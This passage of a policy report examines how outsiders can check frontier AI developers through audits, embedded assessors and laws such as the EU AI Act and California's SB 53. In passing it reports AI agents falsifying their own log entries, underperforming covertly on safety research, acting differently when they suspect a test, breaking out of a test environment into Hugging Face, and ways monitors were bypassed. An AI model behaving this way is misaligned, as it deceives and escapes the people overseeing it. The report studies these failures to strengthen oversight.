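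Capability tests also become less useful when the model passes them. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not use the tasks to put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based its overall assessment partly on past trends and a little additional information from Anthropic. Evaluators who run out of hard tasks have to rely more on the developer, and outside checks are supposed to reduce that reliance.

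### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, makes tests of behaviour less reliable because the model may behave differently when it isn't being tested, just as drivers may slow down only for a speed camera. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that in 96% of cases in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

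The figure does not necessarily mean that the model misled its testers in 96% of runs, since it may have considered that it was being tested and dismissed the idea, or behaved well regardless. The figure would also be less worrying if the model suspected a test equally often in ordinary work, because the suspicion would then not help it tell tests from real use. The danger comes from a model that can tell them apart and acts differently as a result. Still, a tester who wanted to use only runs without this suspicion would have had to discard 96 of every 100.

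AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested after the August incident, while newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated. The test results cannot settle this, because either explanation would account for them.

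Testers can also look for clues in the text a model writes as it reasons, provided the text is readable and faithfully reflects what the model is doing. This evidence is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind AISI's post, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its August assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

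Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, AISI's directors, wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026, and the government published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. The methods may still work, but without such proof, a reassuring result for one model is a weak reason to trust its more capable successor.

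### Whether the science is ready

Cotra worries that much of the talk about auditing and verification is premature. An auditor needs a definite claim to check, but companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that someone could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks.

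If Cotra is right, no one can yet reliably certify that a model is safe, but outside researchers could help develop the missing methods. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argue that policy should help to generate scientific evidence as well as draw on it, and that disagreement among experts can prompt policymakers to look for ways to speed this up. On this view, an early outside check is partly an experiment, and its value depends on publishing enough detail for other researchers to improve on it. Redactions like Anthropic's would therefore slow the science as well as reduce public trust.

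More realistic tests may be more dangerous to run. AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. After the incident, it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluations. Sealing off a test protects the public but can make it less realistic and easier for a model to recognise. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio, also writing in *Science*, want governance frameworks to address the prospect of AI systems that nobody can safely test.

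### Checking records, incidents and safeguards

Besides testing models, outside examiners can read the records of what a company's models have already done, investigate incidents, and check whether the company's safeguards work. Records of ordinary work can show behaviour that no tester thought to provoke. They also cover the period before release, which matters more now that risks are emerging during development, as AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns.

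METR has tried this approach across several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the misalignment risks from agents they used internally. The study documented dozens of incidents, according to The Decoder. METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones and the training conditions that produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would lead or at least review these investigations.

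Examiners can test a safeguard without first determining a model's aims. To check a monitor, for example, they can plant 100 harmful actions among thousands of ordinary ones and count how many it flags. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers, working inside Anthropic, found weaknesses in the company's monitoring. A monitor that scores well could still fail against a model that invents a method the examiners did not plant, so they would need to repeat the test as models improve.

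Records describe past models, and a more capable successor may behave differently. Agents can also tamper with records. At OpenAI, METR found that more than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications it saw were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out that some agents had successfully altered their records. Developers would therefore have to keep logs out of reach of the agents that generate them.

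There are also far more transcripts than people can read. A first automated scan of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts left 9.2 million for closer review, which Anthropic assigned to Claude. Outside examiners will often need AI for the same reason, so the covert underperformance that OpenAI found is a problem for them too. GPT-6 Astra showed a tendency to do worse on safety research, though the model that METR used at OpenAI showed essentially none. Examiners could guard against this by using models from more than one developer and by planting known problems in the records to see whether the models report them.

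## What makes a check independent

A developer can hire an evaluator it does not own and still choose the questions, limit what the evaluator sees and delete parts of the report. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard than separate ownership. It requires that evaluators be free to use their own judgement and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers and other resources. They must also have the practical means to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep assessing models over time.

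A joint test of AI agents by government AI institutes in 2025 shows why an institute needs the means to run models itself. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and received credit as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the published record does not show Kenya running any of the models. Adan and colleagues do not conclude that Kenya was unable to run them. An institute that can write test tasks but cannot run them on a model depends on its partners for the results.

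### Six decisions the developer may control

Any check involves six decisions: who selects the checker, who pays, what access the checker is guaranteed, who sets the questions, who may edit or withhold the findings, and what happens after a bad result. A developer that controls even one of these decisions can weaken the check.

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis show the risk of letting the party being evaluated both choose and pay its evaluator. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI developers should pay for evaluations but not choose who carries them out. A separate administrator would assign the evaluator. The developer could object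 to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not pick the replacement.

Paying an evaluator the same fee whatever the result removes only the most direct financial pressure, because the evaluator may still worry about the next contract. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) doubt in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI auditors could stay below those limits, because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor paid equally by five developers would get 20% of its fees from each.

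The checker also needs a right to evidence that does not depend on the developer's willingness to share it. In the scheme Kalkar and colleagues propose, the evaluator first writes a plan stating the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence needed. An oversight body decides whether the requests are proportionate, and an arbitrator settles disputes. If the developer still does not provide the evidence, the evaluator can report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. Without that option, a developer could withhold a damaging record and pass by default.

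A developer that chooses an evaluator's questions can limit them to harmless ones, so even honest answers may not reveal serious risks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and widen the inquiry when they find something unexpected. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to decide which risks call for a check, so that evaluators do not impose their own priorities. The two positions are compatible if lawmakers specify the risk and evaluators decide how to test for it.

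Developers' control over what evaluators publish varies widely. When METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents, the terms let OpenAI redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement. Dario Amodei has proposed narrower grounds for redaction at Anthropic: security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity and the confidences of third parties. Under these terms, a developer could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Commercial sensitivity is the ground most open to abuse, since almost any bad finding could cost a company sales. An evaluator can limit the damage by stating whether a redaction affects its conclusions.

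Kalkar and colleagues treat findings as "evidence, not verdicts". After a bad result, the company would document its repairs, the evaluator would test them, and unresolved problems would stay on the record. Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would then decide what to do. This keeps evaluators from becoming regulators, but it works only if a regulator, court, insurer or buyer has both the power and a reason to act.

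### What makes a check scientific

An evaluator free of all outside influence can still do poor work, or apply a method well but learn little because it does not measure what people think it measures. Forensic science has faced both problems. Reviewers examine the evidence behind techniques such as matching marks or samples, and laboratories take proficiency tests to show that their staff can apply them. Kalkar and colleagues want similar proficiency tests for AI evaluators, included in routine work where possible so that the evaluators do not know which cases are tests. For example, an organiser might give them a model with a planted flaw.

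Evaluators can also register their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results. If they register a limit of five failures in 1,000 runs, they cannot quietly raise it to eight afterwards. They can still explore beyond the planned tests, as long as they report later discoveries separately.

Reproducing the results is harder than in most sciences, because few outsiders have the same access and evaluators keep some test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. Brundage and colleagues ask only that another auditor with the unredacted report and the same access should be able to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions. They also suggest measuring how often auditors agree given the same evidence. If two competent teams often disagreed, a confident report from either would deserve less trust.

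The evaluators' report should state what they did not test, how uncertain they are and which results conflict. Companies may correct factual errors, but their objections and the evaluators' replies should be public so that readers can judge who has the better argument.

### Five arrangements compared

No arrangement does well on every criterion. The table describes typical versions of each. Accredited auditing of frontier developers is still largely a proposal, and bank supervision is the model for an examiner with legal powers.

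| Arrangement | Who selects and pays | Access | Questions and publication | After a bad result | How others can check the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted evaluator | The developer selects and often pays | Whatever the contract allows, usually remote use of a model | Both negotiable | The developer decides | Only if the contract lets the evaluator publish its methods |
| Accredited auditor | A separate fund, in the stronger proposals | Standard terms, with arbitration | Common standards plus the auditor's judgement; public summary | Regulators, insurers and buyers can respond | An oversight body can inspect or repeat the audit |
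| Embedded assessment | The developer selects; funding varies | Close to that of staff, but by consent | Agreed in advance; the developer may redact | Senior staff, then the board | A public report, with much of the evidence kept inside |
| Government institute | The state | By agreement, for unreleased models | Mostly the institute's choice, within agreed limits | The developer decides, unless another agency has powers | Published research and selected results |
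| Examiner with legal powers | The state selects; firms may have to pay | Compulsory | The examiner's choice; findings often confidential | Orders or penalties | Courts and higher officials |

The examiner is strongest on access and consequences, but legal powers are of little use to officials who cannot tell whether a monitoring system works. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists in such a fast-moving field. They want private auditors to do most of the work while governments set minimum standards and punish negligent audits, which they say would also avoid concentrating power over AI in one institution. Many of them work for organisations that could sell or conduct such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the proposal.

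Existing law offers ways to combine the arrangements. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to be reviewed by an outside "skilled person". Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays. An AI regulator could order such a review without employing every kind of specialist, but it would need to appoint the reviewer itself to prevent the developer from choosing a lenient one.

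### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as a rigorous examination of a developer's systems, practices and safety claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper focuses on models that are not open-weight. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can give a false picture of the rest. An auditor who examines a carefully guarded public model learns little about an internal model with wider permissions. Settings may also change after a test, components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and a well-protected product may run on poorly protected weights.

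AI Assurance Levels, which run from AAL-1 to AAL-4, indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, whether those findings are good or bad. An auditor could therefore conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Duration | Evidence required | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Remote access to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; written statements; some interviews | Most of what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 |
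| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to models' inner workings; samples of logs; records of computing use; decision records; interviews across teams | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; detailed accounts of computing use; authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring equipment works and no elaborate collusion has occurred | Several million dollars a year |
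| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the chips, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | Very little, beyond well-studied cryptography and the absence of wholly new tricks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost figures are loose estimates. For now, they propose AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers, which they define as those within a year of the best general performance. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, such as those that have built a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

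### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that its newest model "is never used internally without monitoring". One unmonitored session would disprove the claim, but confirming it would be very hard because it covers every internal use.

At AAL-1, an auditor would spend a few weeks reading the monitoring policy, interviewing the people in charge and collecting a signed statement that the policy applies to all internal use. The auditor might notice that the policy exempts some kinds of work. If not, the auditor could honestly report only that the company says it monitors all internal use and that nothing in the documents contradicts this.

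An AAL-2 auditor would test the claim directly by drawing sessions at random from the company's logs and running new ones to see whether the monitor picks them up. As with clean test runs, a perfect sample would not rule out rare failures. If all of 3,000 randomly chosen sessions had been monitored, the auditor could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.1% of logged sessions were unmonitored. The sample would not cover sessions missing from the logs.

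Those gaps may fall in the most dangerous work. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic went unmonitored, yet the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. METR found that in Anthropic's systems, changing one setting could make an agent's traffic look as if it came from another program and bypass the monitors. The monitors also missed the work of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts. An AAL-2 auditor would therefore have to sample heavily from the most dangerous kinds of work as well as at random.

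At AAL-3, the auditor would compare the logs with an independent measure of how much the model was running. If data-centre records showed that the model had used 10,000 chip-hours in a week, and monitored sessions explained only 9,900, someone would have to account for the other 100. A comparison accurate to within 1% could not reveal smaller amounts of unmonitored use. The auditor would watch continuously and withdraw the finding if changes to the company's systems undermined it. These checks would catch most attempts at concealment, but perhaps not one in which staff tampered with the measuring equipment.

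An AAL-4 team would assume that the company was trying to cheat. Chips would produce cryptographic evidence of what software they were running, and laboratories would take apart a sample of them to look for tampering. Separate teams would make surprise inspections and interview staff. Because an employee could carry a model's weights out on a USB stick and run the model elsewhere, the scheme would also reward people who reported theft or hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues envision uses as demanding as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, but they do not promise an absolute guarantee even then.

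The claim could pass at every level and still offer little protection, because it doesn't cover whether the monitor works. METR found that basic jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its instructions, reliably fooled Anthropic's monitors even when the monitors had been warned about the attack. A more useful claim would include the share of harmful actions the monitor catches and how soon a person reviews them.

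### Assessors who work inside the company

External tests came too late to catch the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release, whereas the incident arose much earlier in development. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing outside experts in the developer's offices with access similar to employees'. The American nuclear regulator already stations at least two resident inspectors at every power plant.

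METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found the weaknesses described above. Anthropic fixed the gap in subagent monitoring within 24 hours of learning about it. The setting that misdirected traffic would have been hard to find without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems, which supports the case for working inside the company.

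Charnock and colleagues would have every embedded assessment cover at least three areas:

1. Monitoring of internal agents: whether monitors cover the work that matters, recognise harmful behaviour and alert someone in time to stop it.
2. Security controls and permissions: whether agents can escape their restricted environments, or obtain passwords, data or computing power that their tasks do not require.
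3. Alignment: whether models behave as intended throughout training and use, and whether today's methods are likely to work on models three, six and twelve months ahead.

The third area requires access to versions of a model saved during training. For example, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20% during one period of reinforcement learning. Someone with access to only the finished model could measure the final share but would not know when it grew or what training preceded the growth.

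Assessors would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or, where appropriate, as senior alignment researchers. This would include live systems, internal documents, staff interviews and relevant messaging channels. The developer would grant further requests by default and give specific reasons for any refusal. The assessment would run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive material, but the assessors would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

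Even these terms fall short of AAL-3, under which auditors could examine any decision in the company. Few employees can do that, so giving auditors the same access as employees still limits what they can examine.

Assessors would take concerns first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and serious or unresolved ones to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Charnock and colleagues also want a route to a government agency for especially serious cases the company has failed to address. The agreement would name the agency and specify when assessors could contact it and what evidence they could share. They leave this route out of their recommended starting point because developers may refuse to volunteer for it, but they list it as a priority for extending the scheme. Until it exists, assessors who disagree with the board can publish what the redaction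 rules allow or rely on whatever legal protection whistleblowers have.

Companies have begun to adopt parts of the idea. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Evaluators also need more than access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions.

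### Secrets, stolen weights and scarce experts

An assessor working in a developer's offices may overhear plans that have nothing to do with safety. Developers can keep assessors away from unrelated work, restrict what they take off the premises and require them to wait before joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues note that an assessor bound by such rules could pose less of a risk than an employee who is free to move straight to a rival. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving different readers different versions of the results. The company and the oversight body would receive everything, a business using the model would receive the findings relevant to its own product, and the public would receive a statement of the scope, result and limitations. This protects secrets, but the public has to trust people who have seen more of the results.

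The weights may be easier to protect on site. Remote testing can require a company to send access credentials over the internet, and a thief who broke into the evaluator's network might use them to steal a model or disable its safeguards. On site, assessors can use company laptops in locked rooms, with only the access the task requires and a log of everything they do. European Central Bank inspectors already work in secured offices with read-only access to a bank's systems. Researchers have also tested software that lets an evaluator examine a model inside protected hardware without either side seeing the other's secrets, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

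The shortage of experts is harder to fix quickly. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at specialised non-profits and government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, so a permanent team of five at each of five developers could require all of its staff. The proposed remedies are to train academic researchers, certify specialists in fields such as biosecurity, and let a lead auditor hire subcontractors while remaining responsible for the result. Continuous assessment of every frontier developer will probably have to wait until some of this happens, with periodic reviews in the meantime.

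### Dependence and closeness

Several schemes make an industry pay for scrutiny without letting each company choose its examiner. American public companies pay compulsory fees to the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees that fund the government's review of their clinical trials. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar compulsory fund for AI. Part of it would be a protected reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on its platforms, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

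Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk, but recommend no particular model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Based on the evidence from credit ratings, a compulsory fund looks better than payment by the client, though it needs legislation.

An evaluator can lose access as well as money. METR took no payment for its investigation at OpenAI, but it still needed OpenAI's permission to enter. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat "No", partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. This is a fair objection to calling the arrangement oversight, but a less persuasive reason to dismiss the work, since METR's researcher found flaws that Anthropic then fixed. A contract with a fixed term and guaranteed access would reduce the pressure on evaluators,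 and a legal right of entry would remove most of it.

Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the standards of financial auditing. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally, but neither condition covers friendship. People who share friends and training may also share assumptions about which dangers matter, and so may miss the same things even if the evaluators have no wish to please the company.

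The usual remedies are to disclose such ties, rotate assessors and impose a waiting period before anyone moves between an evaluator and a company it has assessed. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of a developer contribute narrow technical work but not lead the audit. Kalkar and colleagues want teams with a wider range of backgrounds, including people who know the settings in which AI is used. Rotation is difficult when experts are scarce, because each replacement has to learn the company's systems from the beginning. Where an evaluator has too few people to rotate, Charnock and colleagues suggest that members of its staff who do not work inside the developer review the findings. This is easier than rotation, but it helps less if the reviewers have the same friends as the assessors.

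## Laws already in force in Europe, American states and Asia

Some governments give officials a legal right to examine frontier developers, while others only require developers to publish or submit documents. The European Union, California, South Korea and China have laws in force. New York and Illinois have enacted laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois has delayed its main requirements until 2028.

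| Law | What triggers the main duties | Main duties | Who checks | What the checker can see | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10<sup>25</sup> operations (a presumption), or designation by the Commission | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model | The Commission's AI Office, with outside experts if it appoints them | Documents, and the model itself | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
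| California, SB 53 | Training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report risk assessments and incidents | State officials | What the developer submits | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same two tests | Similar, with faster incident reports | A new state office | What the developer submits | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
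| Illinois, SB 315 | Same two tests | Similar, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | An auditor hired by the developer | Evidence of compliance and internal controls | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Training of at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with further criteria | Identify and reduce risks, monitor incidents, send results to the ministry | The science ministry | Documents and premises, if it suspects a violation | 30 million won (about $20,000) for defying an order |
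| China, generative AI rules | A public service able to influence opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment, algorithm filing, content controls | The internet regulator | The service, its training data and its algorithms | Suspension, plus fines under other laws |

### Europe's threshold and the duties above it

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The total includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, even that used to generate synthetic training data, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by leaving out later stages. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it, which can be before training ends.

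The amount of compute used only provisionally determines whether a model is classed as posing systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model poses no such risk despite the compute used, according to the law firm WilmerHale's guide *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its size, training data, benchmark results and reach in the European market. Officials can therefore exempt models that the threshold wrongly includes and add those it misses, which a fixed cut-off would not allow.

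The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce dangers including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out detailed steps for meeting these general duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but providers that do not sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

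The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It can report before finishing its investigation. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes this as a duty to report what is known, and the provider must record what is still missing.

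Europe's main provision on independent checks is also in the code. Before releasing a model, a signatory must have qualified external evaluators test it for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. A signatory can skip the external tests only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment, or if the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of an adequate search.

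Few people are qualified to do this work, so a developer could often truthfully say that it found nobody. It would then have to account for the added uncertainty in its risk assessment, but its own staff write that assessment. A signatory that does use external evaluators chooses them itself, an arrangement that worked badly for credit ratings.

### Who may examine a model in Europe

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained powers to enforce these duties. Its AI Office can demand documents and information from any provider that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through an interface or inspect its source code. The Commission can then require safeguards, restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market.

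The European Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations for it. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, covers how it selects them and the technical means by which providers must grant access. These experts owe their appointment to the Commission and have a legal basis for access, whereas METR needed OpenAI's permission to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

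The EU can fine a provider for obstruction as well as for unsafe practices. As The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* notes, refusing an information request is punishable in itself, as are giving misleading answers and denying access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, and California would have to prove 600 separate violations to fine a company that much.

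Scientists can also prompt the Commission to act. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). According to the Commission's page on the panel, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and most members are academics, appointed in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. The regulation that set up the panel calls for members to declare their interests publicly.

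The scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. A simple majority of the panel must approve the alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission may then demand information, evaluate the model, request measures from its provider or designate the model as having systemic risk.

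This is the clearest link between independent scientific advice and heavier duties in any of the six laws, but the Commission decides whether to act on an alert. The panel also has no right to demand evidence directly from a developer and must ask the Commission to request it. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that improves itself.

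The AI Office may struggle to use all these powers. Before they took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff but no power to compel anyone. The Act does not oblige the AI Office to evaluate any particular model, so a model could reach the European market before any official has tested it.

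### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission began in August 2026 by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

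OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where these had affected the EU, and how their safety practices had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

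The investigations may depend on whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test environment. Some lawyers argue that it does not, because both companies' incidents happened during testing.

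The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The agents broke into real companies' systems, but an accidental escape from a laboratory is hard to fit into that definition.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is weaker for a model that never leaves the company than for one the company later sells, because the duty to assess a sold model's risks would depend on tests done before the sale. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, which attributed the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model".

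Andrš argues that the Act may cover even a model used only inside a company. Pistillo's memorandum for Apollo Research, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), sets out four readings that could support this view. Under one of them, a company puts an AI system into service when it gives the system to its own staff to use in the EU, and the general-purpose model inside the system is covered too. Developers could not then call everything before release "testing", since employees may have been using the model for ordinary work for months. But this reading depends on use in the EU, and much internal deployment happens elsewhere. Pistillo also examines an exception for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which would be harder to invoke for a model that also wrote the company's commercial code.

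The lawyers who favour a broad exemption read the text more plainly, but their opponents' reading better fits the Act's purpose, since a duty to prevent loss of control achieves little if it begins only after the most dangerous stage has ended. The Commission could avoid part of the dispute by relying on the rules about information. It could fine either company if that company had given incomplete or misleading answers to a valid request, without deciding whether the test itself was exempt.

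OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report, but warn that it may not require one for future incidents.

### California's SB 53

California's law, in force since January 2026, defines two levels of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

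Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a start-up that trained a model of this size would have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. Only a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The legislature acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose such risks and that further legislation may then be necessary.

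SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Large developers must describe how they test for abilities that could create such a risk and how they respond to the results.

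The state's law explicitly covers internal deployment, whereas coverage under European law depends on how its definitions are interpreted. A large developer must review its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the resulting catastrophic risk, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office keeps these summaries confidential.

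SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties and to disclose how far third parties were involved in assessing a new model. It does not require an outside check, so a developer could lawfully report that no third party took part. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose. Developers can redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

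The law forbids materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, so officials can test a developer's statements against other evidence. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. But a developer has a defence if it made a false statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. Only the attorney general can seek penalties.

### An incident that SB 53 did not cover

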